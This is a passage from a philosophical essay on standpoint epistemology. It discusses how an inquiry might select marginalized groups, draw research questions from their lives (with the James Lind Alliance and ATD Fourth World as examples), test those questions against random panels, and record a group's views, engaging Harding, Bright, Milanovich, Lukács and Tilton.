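In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, Alkire and Foster (2009) use the term "union approach" for this kind of rule, under which one deprivation is enough. They warn that with many measures it can classify most of a population as poor. The opposite approach requires deprivation on every measure, so it misses people who have several severe problems but are healthy. Their own method sets one cutoff for each measure and another for how many deprivations a person must have.

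If the five groups' organizers count a score of 6 or more as a deprivation and require at least two deprivations, only D qualifies. If they raise the score cutoff to 7, D has no deprivations and no group qualifies. Raising the cutoff by one point therefore moves D from the most deprived group to the least deprived.

The organizers might also care about the pair more than about each group separately. If they want someone with close knowledge of each problem, they can take the higher of the pair's two scores on each measure and add these up. Any two of A, B and C then total 22, while D with any of them totals 21. D is a slightly worse choice on this test because it doesn't know any one problem as well as the others do. So even the most robust choice in the table depends on what the organizers want from the groups.

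*Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification* shows that the weights in this family of measures don't reliably indicate how much each deprivation matters. For example, suppose three deprivations have weights of 45%, 35% and 20%, and a person needs at least half the total to count as poor. A person would then need any two of the three deprivations, which is also true with equal weights, so both sets of weights identify the same people. Members of the public could spend months debating which set to use without changing who counts as poor.

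Someone could also manipulate the scores without falsifying any data. With equal weights, an official who wanted to exclude C could classify it with E. If the two groups are the same size, their average scores add up to 13, and B takes C's place. People who draw electoral boundaries can do something similar. Kymlicka quotes a Canadian royal commission's warning that voters with a common interest lose influence when a boundary divides them between constituencies.

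Even measuring voice honestly can give odd results. By Kymlicka's figures, Canadian women had about a quarter of the seats their share of the population would justify, visible minorities a third, and Aboriginal people slightly less than a third. By this measure women had the least voice, but few people would conclude that a white woman in Toronto had less political influence than an Aboriginal man on a remote reserve.

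### Disputed, mixed and unnamed groups

Some groups call themselves marginalized while others see them as dominant. Suppose a religious community teaches that daughters must look after their parents at home. Its elders say that ministry officials despise their way of life and never consult them. Women who have left say that the elders dominate their daughters. Both may be right. Organizers can check the elders' complaint against the ministry's records without deciding whether the elders are oppressed overall. The organizers could start from the elders' lives to ask how the state treats religious families, and from the daughters' lives to ask who looks after parents. They would need to interview the daughters out of the elders' hearing.

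Young holds that for every oppressed group, some other group is privileged in relation to it, though members of the privileged group may only be doing their jobs. Organizers could therefore ask each group that claims to be oppressed which arrangement harms its members and who gains from it. This won't weed out every weak claim, since rich taxpayers who feel persecuted could answer these questions too, but it will make most claims specific enough to investigate.

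Other groups may be dangerous. If members of a movement threaten foreign care workers, the workers won't speak freely with them in the room. Researchers could still start from the members' lives without bringing them into meetings with the workers, by finding out why they joined and including questions that come from their lives. Officials will be tempted to use this exception against anyone troublesome, so they should need evidence of threats or violence. Even that standard would have kept out many enslaved people who rebelled, so the inquiry should keep excluded people's questions on its agenda.

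Many people are disadvantaged in one respect and powerful in another. A lawyer may give up promotions to look after her father while paying his care worker as little as she can. A single score for overall disadvantage would average these facts. It makes more sense to start from the lawyer's life when asking about unpaid care, and from the care worker's when asking about wages, since the lawyer is the employer.

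Scores can't identify groups that nobody has named, because researchers collect data using existing categories. *Feminist Philosophy of Science* recounts how women came to recognize sexual harassment by comparing experiences. Organizers could therefore keep a file of complaints that fit no category and pay for people with similar complaints to meet, though many of these meetings would produce nothing useful.

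### Reasons, appeals and random places

A sensible procedure would combine the rules. The topic would determine which groups are candidates, measured criteria would produce a shortlist, and anyone could nominate groups that the organizers overlooked. A fixed list could guarantee a hearing to a few groups that officials have often ignored. Organizers would still have to use judgment, so three safeguards seem worthwhile, though they are not part of Harding's method.

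The organizers should publish a reason for each choice. In the example, they could say that they chose D because it gets a place under nearly every weighting, and C because they gave the three measures equal weight. They should add that B would have replaced C if they had doubled the weight of political voice. Alkire and Foster take a similar view, quoting Foster and Amartya Sen's remark that weights must "remain open to criticism and chastisement". Publishing reasons takes time and has other drawbacks. Applicants learn which phrases work, and a report that names undocumented care workers in a small town could lead the police to them. In such cases, the organizers could publish the reason without the details and let an independent reviewer see the rest.

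Groups also need a way to appeal the selection, and the organizers should not appoint the people who hear the appeals. Appeals could correct mistakes of fact. For example, if B showed that its exposure to coercion deserved a 6 instead of a 4, its total with equal weights would rise to 18 and it would displace C. C might then appeal too, and the inquiry might never start. Keeping some places in reserve would let a successful appeal add a group without removing another. But each added group leaves less time for the others, and groups with lawyers will probably win more often. Letting outsiders appeal on a group's behalf, and not requiring legal forms, would reduce that advantage somewhat.

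Finally, the organizers could fill some places at random. Kymlicka observes that if a legislature should ideally mirror the public, it follows logically that its members should be chosen by lot. Here the random places are meant to find people whom every other rule has missed, and nobody can lobby for a random place. The organizers should draw from the whole population because groups could flood a list of applicants.

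A few places filled at random will probably miss a small group that nobody has named. If the group makes up 1% of the population, twenty places have an 18% chance of including one of its members, and less than a 2% chance of including two who could compare experiences. With 300 places, the chances rise to 95% and 80%. For a group of one million in a world of ten billion, it would take about 30,000 places to have a 95% chance of including even one member. That would be far too expensive for a ministry, though perhaps not for a long reflection.

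Most of the people drawn would belong to familiar groups and might have little new to add. The people an inquiry most needs may also be the most likely to decline, so the organizers would have to pay participants and cover their shifts at work.

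## Turning lives into questions

Harding recommends that inquirers look at what people in the starting group do all day, who relies on that work and what gets in their way, and try to find questions that the inquiry hasn't asked. If a ministry chose care workers as its starting group and instead asked ten thousand of them whether adult children should pay more towards their parents' care, it would learn what they think about a question that officials wrote.

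In a note to her 1993 essay, Harding recommends thinking of inquiry as a journey that starts from women's lives but can end a long way from them. She thinks people misunderstand her more easily when they talk about seeing things from women's perspective.

### Smith's example of care work

Dorothy Smith's example of the care work that frees men for abstract thought shows where such questions come from. This work includes looking after babies, old people, the sick and the men themselves, who probably notice it only when somebody does it badly. Harding adds that even rich women with many servants are still responsible for it in ways their brothers aren't.

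People who don't see domestic work and care as work won't ask how society came to assign them to women. Harding says this work disappears into "nature". Her examples are sociobiologists who considered altruistic behavior natural for females and unnatural for males, and the many Marxists who were reluctant to include domestic work in their accounts of working-class labor.

Starting from a woman's working day leads to Smith's questions about the whole society. Why do mostly women get the work of looking after people? What happens to the economy, the state, the family and the schools when a society gives the care of bodies and feelings to one group and "head" work to another? Someone who believes that women look after people by nature sees nothing here to explain.

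Harding also doubts that care work and management are so separate. Care takes thought, and managers do bodily and emotional work that nobody acknowledges. A ministry could ask why, when it sets pay, it treats drafting a budget as a skill but calming a frightened man with dementia as a natural gift.

The example suggests a method, though Harding doesn't give one. Researchers would write down what people in the group do, hour by hour, then find out who benefits and how those who benefit explain the arrangement. Wherever the explanation is that things are naturally like that, researchers would look for another one. Some of the resulting questions will be useless, because some things do have natural explanations.

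### The James Lind Alliance

Medical researchers in Britain have a well-tested way of collecting questions from people outside research. The James Lind Alliance, a non-profit initiative founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to decide what researchers should study. Crowe (2015), in *Do patients and clinicians research priorities really matter?*, says the original idea was to combine the daily lives of people with long-term conditions and the experience of the practitioners who care for them. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that the Alliance has since supported more than two hundred partnerships.

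Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, describe the steps:

1. The partnership surveys patients, carers and clinicians, usually with an open request for questions they would like research to answer.
2. An information specialist combines similar suggestions and removes any that recent reviews of the evidence have already settled.
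3. Patients, carers and clinicians vote for a month or two, usually online, to produce a shortlist of up to 30 questions.
4. At a workshop, small groups rank the shortlist in up to three rounds, changing members along the way, and then everyone agrees on the top ten.

Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships, on conditions from asthma to pressure ulcers, with random samples of trials that were recruiting patients in the UK. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the partnerships' priorities, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. Exercise, diet, psychological therapy, social care and similar treatments made up 59% of those in the partnerships' priorities but only about 3% of those in commercial trials. The asthma partnership was very enthusiastic about breathing exercises, a subject that Stephen Holgate, who chaired a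 national group of respiratory researchers, said would never have come up otherwise. A funder then paid for a trial.

This is decent evidence that researchers were neglecting questions that mattered to other people, but weaker evidence for Harding. Clinicians helped draw up the lists, so the comparison can't separate their preferences from the patients'. Companies also test drugs because they can sell them, and would probably keep doing so even if they met more patients. Crowe and colleagues add that drug trials are easier to design, and that researchers may study other treatments in ways a trial registry doesn't capture.

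The patients who take part may not be the ones with the least power, either. At a separate series of workshops in south-west England where patients and carers wrote research questions, the participants were typically retired and white, like much of the local population, according to *Does funded research reflect the priorities of people living with type 1 diabetes?*

A question that gets onto a priority list may still go unanswered. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance...*, matched 452 studies of childhood cancer, worth nearly £113 million, with 23 priorities set by a partnership that included children. Studies of more effective and kinder treatments received £94 million. Making hospital a better experience, the children's first choice, received nothing. The children's examples included better food, internet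 and toys, which a hospital could arguably provide without research. But funders also spent nothing on improving life with a Hickman line, a tube that can stay in a child's vein for months. Seventeen funders declined to take part or never replied, so Bish and colleagues may have missed a few studies.

### ATD Fourth World's research on poverty

Patients in a James Lind partnership choose questions that other people will study. ATD Fourth World, an international movement against poverty, went further by including people in poverty among the researchers in a project with the University of Oxford. Osinski's *From Consultation to Coproduction* compares this project with an earlier World Bank study, *Voices of the Poor*. As the title indicates, the difference is between consulting people and producing the research with them.

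*The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* (Bray, De Laat and colleagues, 2019) describes the work of teams in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each team had nine to fifteen members, four to six of whom had lived in poverty. The teams set up separate discussion groups for people in poverty, practitioners such as social workers, and academics. In all, 1,091 people took part, 665 of them in poverty. Each group met for half a day to two days and made its own list of what poverty consists of.

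Team members who had lived in poverty then summarized the lists from groups like their own, and the practitioners and academics did the same for theirs. The three sides argued over a common list only after finishing these summaries. The countries produced about 70 dimensions of poverty in total. In September 2018, 32 delegates spent a week comparing these and reduced them to nine.

Three of the nine dimensions of poverty were familiar: lack of decent work, too little income, and material and social deprivation. Policymakers had rarely considered the other six, which include disempowerment, maltreatment by institutions and unrecognized contributions. The ten indicators of the global poverty index, such as electricity and years of school, cover none of them. In Tanzania, for example, a teacher punished pupils for not tucking in their shirts, unaware that they were hiding torn shorts. An official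 counting uniforms could have recorded that these children had uniforms.

The new dimensions change what a researcher would ask. Someone who thinks of poverty as a lack of things asks what poor people need, while someone who has heard about the shirts also asks how teachers, officials and neighbors treat them. The dimension of unrecognized contributions resembles Smith's example, and one Bolivian participant who could knit and recycle complained that "our skills are made invisible". Some of this has already become survey questions. ATD Fourth World's *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* recounts in a follow-up that people in poverty helped France's national statistics institute write a questionnaire about institutional maltreatment in late 2020.

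It is less clear that only people in poverty could have supplied the new dimensions. Bray and colleagues report that all three kinds of participants agreed very closely on the importance of how others treat the poor. The participants may have reached that agreement during the joint discussions. But if the academics had already put maltreatment on their own lists, policymakers could have learned about it by asking academics a better question. Publishing the three sets of lists as they stood before they were merged would help settle this.

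### Whether to let people live indefinitely

Suppose a long reflection has to decide whether to let people extend their lives indefinitely. A panel of philosophers might list these questions:

1. Is death still bad for someone who has had a long and full life?
2. Would an endless life become boring?
3. Would someone still be the same person after a thousand years?
4. Is it fair if only some people can afford the treatment?
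5. If the old don't die, may the living refuse to make room for new people?

It is a good list. Now suppose that researchers follow some home care workers through their shifts and then work with them on a second list. Real care workers might well raise other things, but the results could look like this:

| What happens in the work | Question |
| --- | --- |
| A worker washes and feeds a man who has had severe dementia for nine years | Will the treatment add healthy years or years of needing help, and who will give the help? |
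| A worker of 58 has a damaged back and is counting the years to her pension | If people live for centuries, when may someone in a heavy job stop? |
| A daughter gave up her career to look after her mother | Do duties to parents last as long as the parents do? |
| A client agrees to every operation because her son wants her to | Could people refuse more life without their families pressing them? |
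| Another client keeps apologizing for being a burden | Who would come under pressure to stop the treatment? |

The first of these questions splits the original issue in two. The philosophers had assumed that a longer life would be a healthy one. An early treatment might add only twenty years, and the need for care would depend heavily on whether those years were healthy. If people live to 80 and need daily care for the last three years, then in a stable population about 4% of people need care at any time. Twenty more healthy years would reduce that share to 3%, while twenty more years of dependence would raise it to 23%. If each carer could look after three people, about one person in thirteen would then have to be a carer.

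Philosophers can fairly assume, in a thought experiment, a treatment that keeps people young, but a civilization would have to decide about the treatments it actually had, and the first ones might work badly. The question about pensions would remain even if everyone stayed healthy, because people who could work forever might have to keep working.

Question 4 on the philosophers' list, about who gets the treatment, also changes. Considering the care workers' lives adds the question of whose labor supports the people who get it. A rich country could give the treatment to every citizen and still bring in nurses from countries that can't afford it. Questions 2 and 3 stay much the same. I see no reason to expect anyone to learn about personal identity from working in a care home.

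Starting from the lives of poor old people would produce another list of questions. Bray and colleagues' project included 46 people over 60 living in poverty in Tanzania. They described losing partners and siblings, fearing abandonment, and having no say in local decisions. In-laws denied widows their inheritance. The findings are exploratory and come from one country, but they suggest two questions. Would a society that ignores people at 70 listen to them at 170? Could a woman who outlived several husbands keep a home?

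None of this shows whether indefinite life would be good. Biologists would have to find out which years a treatment adds, and economists could estimate how many carers it would require. A philosopher could have thought of every question in the table, and some probably have.

### Auditing the inquirers

Care workers' questions can still be lost between the first survey and the final agenda. Harding thinks scientific institutions will be neither willing nor competent to police themselves until they are better integrated into democratic projects. A study of one James Lind partnership, on type 1 diabetes, shows how someone else could check whether questions have been lost.

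Snow, Crocker and Crowe (2015), in *Missed opportunities for impact in patient and carer involvement*, re-examined the partnership's data. In 2010, 583 people had sent in 1,143 suggestions. An information specialist discarded those that didn't concern treatment and took doubtful cases to a steering group, which at that stage had no patient representatives. Among patients and carers, 35.6% had at least one suggestion rejected, compared with 16.5% of other people. Many of the rejected suggestions were about what causes diabetes, how to prevent it or whether it could be cured.

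At the final workshop, patients and carers noticed that the question about a cure was missing and asked for it to be put back. The partnership agreed, but reworded it to ask whether stem cell therapy was an effective treatment or cure, which is much narrower than asking whether a cure is possible.

The difference in rejection rates may exaggerate the problem, since people who send more suggestions have more chances to have one rejected. A partnership focused on treatments also has to leave something out. But the people who decided what to leave out had not asked patients whether it was the right choice.

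Snow had lived with type 1 diabetes for more than 25 years. Crocker was a specialist in patient involvement with no relevant experience of long-term illness. They sorted the rejected suggestions separately and then compared their results, with advice from Crowe, who had facilitated the partnership. The inquiry into longer lives could copy this arrangement by having care workers and outside researchers audit it together. Somebody other than the organizers should choose and pay them. They would need:

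- every suggested question in its original words, with the group it came from but not the person's name
- a reason for each rejection, merger or rewording, and the name of the official who decided
- the sources of the inquiry's money, and what its funders and staff could gain from each answer
- notes of any topics that the organizers dropped before outsiders joined

The auditors should explain the organizers' beliefs the way they would explain anyone else's. Perhaps philosophers worry about boredom because they enjoy their jobs and fear losing interest in them. The auditors could test this by asking people in many occupations to rank the questions. They should be equally curious about the care workers, who may dwell on staffing because their livelihoods depend on it. Such an explanation doesn't make a question bad, but it helps the auditors guess what else the same people would overlook.

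Snow and colleagues published their study years after the partnership had chosen its priorities, too late to change them. Auditors of a moral inquiry should therefore start before there is a shortlist. They should be able to restore a question or its original wording, reopen the rule about what counts as a question, and demand a written reply from the organizers. They should not be able to delete other people's questions or decide the answers. If the organizers rejected "Who will give the help?" as a policy question rather than an ethical one, the auditors could restore it and make the organizers explain where they draw that line.

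### A comparison with random panels

An inquiry could do all this carefully and still get questions no better than anyone else would have asked. A blind comparison could test for this, like the one suggested for objections to the ministry's policy, but with panels that have different starting points and write their questions without contact with each other.

The closest precedent is *Crowdsourcing research questions in science* (Beck, Brasseur and colleagues, 2022). The Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, a research organization, had invited the public to suggest questions about mental illness and about accidental injuries. Most contributors whose backgrounds were known were patients, patients' relatives, or practitioners such as nurses and therapists. Beck and colleagues mixed these suggestions with questions from scientists' conference papers. One senior scientist rated the questions on mental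 illness and four experts rated those on injuries, without knowing which questions came from the public.

On mental illness, a question picked at random from each member of the public scored lower than the scientists' questions on novelty and scientific impact, and about the same on practical impact. On injuries, the public's questions scored lower on all three. When Beck and colleagues instead took each contributor's best question on mental illness, the public's questions beat the scientists' on every measure. This comparison favors the public because it sets their best questions against all of the scientists', though the scientists' questions had usually been through co-authors and conference reviewers first. Research Professional News reports that the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft funded three research groups to pursue the public's ideas.

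Beck and colleagues found that people who submitted many questions didn't write better ones on average, but had more chances to write a very good one. If each question has a 5% chance of being excellent, someone who submits ten has a 40% chance of writing at least one excellent question, and someone who submits fifty has a 92% chance. In a fair test, the panels must therefore submit equal numbers of questions. Nearly 60% of the public's questions merely restated a problem, such as how to help people with hoarding disorder, so every panel should get the same help turning problems into questions.

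The inquiry into longer lives could use four kinds of panel: care workers, philosophers, philosophers who have spent a month accompanying care workers on their shifts, and people drawn at random from the population. Each panel would have the same brief, time and pay, and would submit twenty questions. An editor would put all the questions into the same style so that vocabulary didn't reveal their source, and each panel would check that the editing hadn't changed what its questions meant.

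The random panels are the control. Most of their members aren't philosophers, so they will also think of things that philosophers miss. To support Harding's view, the panels that start from care workers' lives must do better than the random panels. The test also includes philosophers who go on shifts, because Harding holds that outsiders can start from other people's lives too.

| Result | What it would suggest |
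| --- | --- |
| Care workers and the philosophers who went on shifts both beat the random panels and the other philosophers | Harding is right about this topic |
| Only the care workers beat them | Care workers have an advantage, but outsiders can't easily borrow it |
| Care workers and random panels do equally well, and both beat the philosophers | Fresh eyes help, and marginalized lives add nothing special |
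| Nobody beats the philosophers | The method isn't worth its cost on this topic |

The last two results would count against Harding, but one such result wouldn't refute her, because care workers might be the wrong starting group for this topic or might have had too little time together to reach a standpoint. Her defenders should therefore agree beforehand on the topics, the groups and the preparation. If panels that started from marginalized lives failed to beat random panels on, say, ten topics where power plausibly matters, I think her defenders would have to give up the claim that such lives are especially good sources of questions.

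The judges' assumptions remain the weakest part of the test. Novelty is easier to check than importance. In Beck and colleagues' study, two social scientists searched the literature on six of the questions, and their ratings of novelty and impact exactly matched the expert's 72% of the time. For importance, the inquiry could draw judges from all the groups and publish each group's scores separately. A few years later, someone could also check which questions had changed the inquiry's conclusions.

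The test would also have to be fairly large. Suppose judges find 10% of the random panels' questions both new and important, and 20% of the care workers'. An 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 200 questions from each group, or ten panels of each kind. Members of a panel influence one another, so the number needed is probably higher.

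## Establishing what a marginalized group thinks

A poll of home care workers might find that 60% of them consider their work unskilled, because anyone kind could do it. A few care workers who have met every week for two years might have concluded that the work is skilled, that employers call it unskilled in order to pay less for it, and that most of their colleagues have come to believe the employers. If the inquiry into frail parents has to record what care workers think about skill, it can report the poll or the conclusion of the people who have studied the question longest. Philosophers disagree about which is the care workers' standpoint.

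### Counting opinions

Liam Kofi Bright (2024), in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, argues that a marginalized group's standpoint on a question is the view that would win a majority vote of everyone who is both affected and marginalized. The vote is hypothetical, so somebody has to find out how it would go. Bright draws on W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black American sociologist who scorned "car window sociology", meaning opinions people form about a place while passing through it. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, compares Bright's ideal spokesperson to an effective union representative, who finds out what the members think and argues for it.

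Bright wants to drop the achievement thesis, the view that people must achieve a standpoint through struggle. He worries that whoever judges the struggle can decide in advance what its result should be. Achieving a standpoint would then mean coming "to agree with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". In the example, the 60% would be left out of the record because they had not achieved a standpoint, and the weekly group would speak for everyone. Organizers who had read the same books as the weekly group might not notice that most care workers were missing.

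This is a serious charge, but counting needs an interpreter too. Imagine that care workers divide into three equal camps:

| Camp | Most families need paid help | If most families need paid help, the state should pay for it | The state should pay for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each camp is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the group's standpoint is whatever wins each vote, it is inconsistent. The organizers could report all three votes, but a spokesperson who has to argue for a policy must choose which to follow.

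### Criticizing opinions

Milanovich's main objection is that a majority may repeat the ideology that a standpoint is supposed to criticize. In one example, from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, a woman in rural India whose partner is violent talks to people in her community and comes to believe that such violence is normal. If most women there agreed, this would be their standpoint on domestic violence under Bright's definition, and their spokesperson would have to defend it. The majority of a marginalized group can also be prejudiced against another marginalized group.

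Milanovich adds that a count of beliefs leaves out how people came to hold them. In an example Milanovich borrows from Briana Toole, a student who uses a wheelchair answers her college's accessibility survey by reporting missing door buttons. According to Milanovich, the student needs no standpoint to report this, but she could develop one with other people by asking where her shame about her body came from, or by noticing that many trans students also need a safe bathroom. Someone who only tallied the survey would learn about the buttons but probably miss the possible alliance with trans students.

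Milanovich answers the charge of elitism by arguing that a standpoint is an analysis people keep revising, so achieving one doesn't mean accepting a fixed doctrine. On this view, a standpoint that misrepresents members' experience has failed as a description and so can't be critical either. This shows that the achievement thesis needn't be dogmatic, but people can still use it dogmatically, as Milanovich more or less concedes. The weekly group could say that it had represented its colleagues' experience accurately and had only explained away their opinions.

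Bright and Milanovich are partly answering different questions. The poll is better evidence of what care workers believe, while the weekly group may have a better account of why they believe it. It is misleading to present the group's account as if it established what care workers believe.

### Lukács and the party

The Marxist tradition behind standpoint theory includes a cautionary example of how to establish what a group thinks. Lukács (1920), in *Class Consciousness*, defined a class's consciousness as the rational reactions that one can "impute" to its position in the economy. These are the thoughts its members would have if they could fully assess their situation and the interests arising from it, and they are "neither the sum nor the average" of what the members actually think. Lukács thought it very important to describe people's actual opinions, but only as material for analysis,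 and he objected to simply declaring other people's consciousness false.

But Lukács's definition gives workers no way to reject a view imputed to them. Their disagreement may only show that they haven't understood their situation, and somebody then has to say what they would think if they understood it. *Technique or Praxis* describes how Lukács began with an idea of spontaneous revolution, partly taken from Rosa Luxemburg, and moved towards Lenin's practice. In 1925 or 1926, he wrote a defense of his work in which he treated the Communist Party as the incarnation of the workers' class consciousness and gave it absolute authority.

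The Bolshevik government had already used such authority brutally. In March 1921, sailors at the Russian naval base of Kronstadt demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, because they thought the existing soviets no longer expressed the will of workers and peasants. The government, which claimed to rule for the working class, sent the army against them. It didn't need Lukács's theory to do this, but anyone who accepted the theory would have found it hard to say why the sailors' own opinion should count against the party's. Lukács later criticized his account as purely intellectual, and wrote that it would have taken a miracle for imputed consciousness to turn into revolutionary practice.

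Although they are not a ruling party, care workers who meet on Tuesdays are also making a claim about what their colleagues would think if they understood their situation better. An inquiry should treat this claim as a prediction. For example, the group might predict that colleagues would call the work skilled if they knew that hospital assistants earn a third more for similar tasks. The organizers could tell this to a random half of the care workers polled. If 60% of the uninformed half and 35% of the informed half then called the work unskilled, the prediction would have some support. If both figures were 60%, the group should become less confident, and it shouldn't be allowed to count the failed prediction as proof of how deeply their colleagues have absorbed the ideology.

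This test is crude, because some people change their minds only after months of conversation. The organizers could pay randomly chosen care workers to meet for that long, but then social pressure might be what changes their minds. Bright has to make a related choice about his hypothetical voters. If they are people as they are now, they may repeat what their employers have told them. If they are better informed or have deliberated together, someone has to estimate what they would conclude, which is close to what Lukács did.

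### What the jury theorem can show

Bright's case for trusting majorities relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. In its simplest form, it assumes that:

- a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct
- every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above 50%
- voters' errors are independent of one another
- everyone votes for the answer they believe is correct

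Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time with 101 voters and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,001. Bright argues that the conditions for trusting a majority often hold in real situations of oppression. If so, a union that polls its members will usually do better than an organizer who relies on a few friends.

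The same arithmetic supports Milanovich if voters are slightly worse than chance. If 101 voters are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 voters, it is almost always wrong. A ten-point difference in individual reliability determines whether a large poll is excellent evidence or misleading, and the organizers usually can't tell which from the poll itself.

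Independence matters just as much. Suppose employers spread misleading claims about 40% of the questions, and each care worker has a 40% chance of being right on those and a 65% chance on the rest. Each worker is still right 55% of the time on average, but a majority of 101 workers is now right only about 61% of the time, and adding voters doesn't help, as with any shared bias.

The remaining assumption, that voters are sincere, can also fail. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem in Contemporary Epistemic Conditions* raises the possibility that voters choose an option they believe is worse supported because they expect to gain from it. A care worker who thought her job was easy might still call it skilled in a poll that could affect her wages.

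A small group that has thought hard about a question can be as reliable as a much larger one if its members judge independently. Five independent people who are each right 70% of the time will reach the right answer by majority vote about 84% of the time. But five people who have met every week for two years are hardly independent, and if they always agree, the group might be no more reliable than one of its members. Bright raises the same worry about people with humanities PhDs, who may all have learned the same theory from the same teachers.

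Nobody knows any of these percentages for a real moral question. Care workers are surely very reliable about whether their employers pay them for travel between clients, but they might be right 55% of the time or 45% of the time about what children owe their parents. If that question has no correct answer, the theorem doesn't apply. The poll would still show what care workers want, which matters for other reasons.

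### Outsiders who plead ignorance

Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues against using modesty as an excuse for not making a judgment. Officials would be doing this if they tried to avoid the dispute by publishing whatever care workers told them, on the grounds that people who have never done the work can't understand it. Tilton calls the view behind this excuse the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, which holds that a dominant social position firmly limits what a person can know about important aspects of other people's oppression.

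Tilton shows that the thesis follows from two claims that have support among standpoint theorists: only marginalized people can achieve the corresponding standpoint, and people without it can't get its main benefits in any other way. She rejects the first claim, as Harding and Toole do. Marginalized people's advantages are crucial for starting a standpoint, but once some people have worked it out, others can learn it from them.

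Her best evidence is a comparison between two white feminists. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller argued that rape was a means of social control, but her book also drew on the racist myth of the Black rapist, as Angela Davis pointed out. The historian Gerda Lerner had already criticized that myth in 1972, so being white didn't make Brownmiller's mistake inevitable, although one case doesn't show how often people in Lerner's position avoid it.

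Tilton also objects to the thesis on political grounds. If powerful people can't help their ignorance, nobody can blame them for it, and they may even win credit for admitting it. She recognizes the opposite danger, that well-meaning outsiders read a few books and overestimate what they know. She answers that people can achieve a standpoint to a greater or lesser degree. It is hard to judge how far someone has got, but fairly easy to check whether they have read marginalized authors, talked with the people concerned and questioned their own stereotypes.

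She leaves open whether there are moral reasons for silence. It may be unfair, for instance, for a privileged scholar to build a career on the oppression of people shut out of universities. So an official could decline to speak at a care workers' meeting to leave the workers more time. But the official couldn't refuse to assess their arguments afterwards by claiming that only care workers could understand them.

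### Listening, giving weight and deferring

Tilton and Toole distinguish giving someone's testimony special weight from deferring to it. People who defer adopt another person's judgment as their own and stop looking for evidence. People who give testimony special weight take it as a strong reason to investigate, especially when it surprises them. Someone who listens to a claim, hearing it out and trying to understand it, may then do either, or may end up rejecting the claim.

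A numerical example shows the difference between listening to people and giving their reports extra weight. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a care home gets advance warning of its inspections. Care workers would report such warnings in 80% of the homes that get them and, by mistake, in 20% of those that don't. A report from a care worker should then raise the official's estimate to 50%. If the figures for managers were 60% and 40%, the same report from a manager should raise it only to 27%. The official has listened to both but given the care worker more weight. Deferring to the care worker would mean treating the matter as settled, even though there is still a 50% chance that the report is wrong.

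Tilton and Toole accept some deference, such as relying on climate scientists when one lacks the time to study the climate, but they object to habitually deferring to marginalized people. In one of their examples, a non-binary person tells a colleague that it is harmful to mark gender-neutral bathrooms with mermaids and other mythical creatures. A colleague who simply defers may reach the right conclusion, but won't be able to explain it or recognize a similar harm elsewhere.

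Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò adds in Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022) that deference caricatures marginalized people and favors the elite members of their groups. Bright's proposal partly escapes this criticism, since he wants people to defer to the majority rather than to a prominent individual. But the jury theorem shows why the majority may still be wrong.

Harding asks members of dominant groups to listen to marginalized people. Her support for giving their views extra weight is less direct. She writes that marginalized people's lives, "as they understand them", supply especially important research problems, so their understanding should have priority in setting the agenda. She doesn't propose giving their answers extra weight, although someone could reasonably develop her view that way. Deferring to them would conflict with her rule that marginalized lives supply questions and not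 answers. She also wants to keep the idea of objectivity, partly because the world may differ from what any group wants it to be. She applies this to feminists as well, some of whose claims she thinks distort race and class.

An inquiry should sometimes defer to a marginalized group's claim before verifying it. If care workers say that a published quotation would identify one of them to her employer, the organizers should remove it without waiting for proof. Removing it unnecessarily would do little harm, and she bears the risk if it stays.

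### Three ways to record the result

The inquiry could record a group's views in a majority report, in minority reports, or in a critical reading that explains the views and goes back to the group for approval.

| Record | When it fits | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority report | Someone wants to speak for the group, or the question is what its members want or would accept | A secret ballot, with the wording and turnout published |
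| Minority reports | Members' situations differ, or some members have power over others | Dissenters write their own text, anonymously if they wish |
| Critical reading | The question is why members hold a view, and there is evidence of pressure or misinformation | Members can correct it, and the authors say in advance what would count against it |

A majority report is the best default because it is the hardest of the three for organizers to skew towards their own opinions. It should give percentages instead of using phrases like "care workers believe". The organizers could also ask people to vote before and after discussion and publish both results, since a large change would be worth explaining.

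Minority reports matter most when a few people know something that the rest don't. If 8 of 101 care workers live in their clients' homes, they may be the only ones who can say what it is like to be on call all night, but their views would barely show in a vote on working hours. Letting any five members file a report would fix this, though it would also produce some eccentric reports. That seems a minor drawback when the aim is to find questions and objections, which don't need majority support to be good.

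The critical reading is the hardest to get right because it is difficult to decide whether the group must approve it. Requiring majority approval lets members who accept a mistaken ideology block criticism of it, but if approval doesn't matter, whoever writes the reading can attribute their own opinions to the group, as Bright fears. A workable compromise is to ask members about the description and the explanation separately.

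The weekly group's paper might describe what care workers do on a shift and how their employers talk about it. If most care workers reject this description, the authors should correct it or withdraw the paper, because even on Milanovich's account an analysis fails if it misrepresents members' experience. The paper might then argue that the way employers talk has led care workers to undervalue their skills. If most care workers reject this explanation, the authors may still publish it under their own names, with the vote printed beside it, but they must not call it the care workers' view. Others can then judge the argument on its merits, as Tilton would want.

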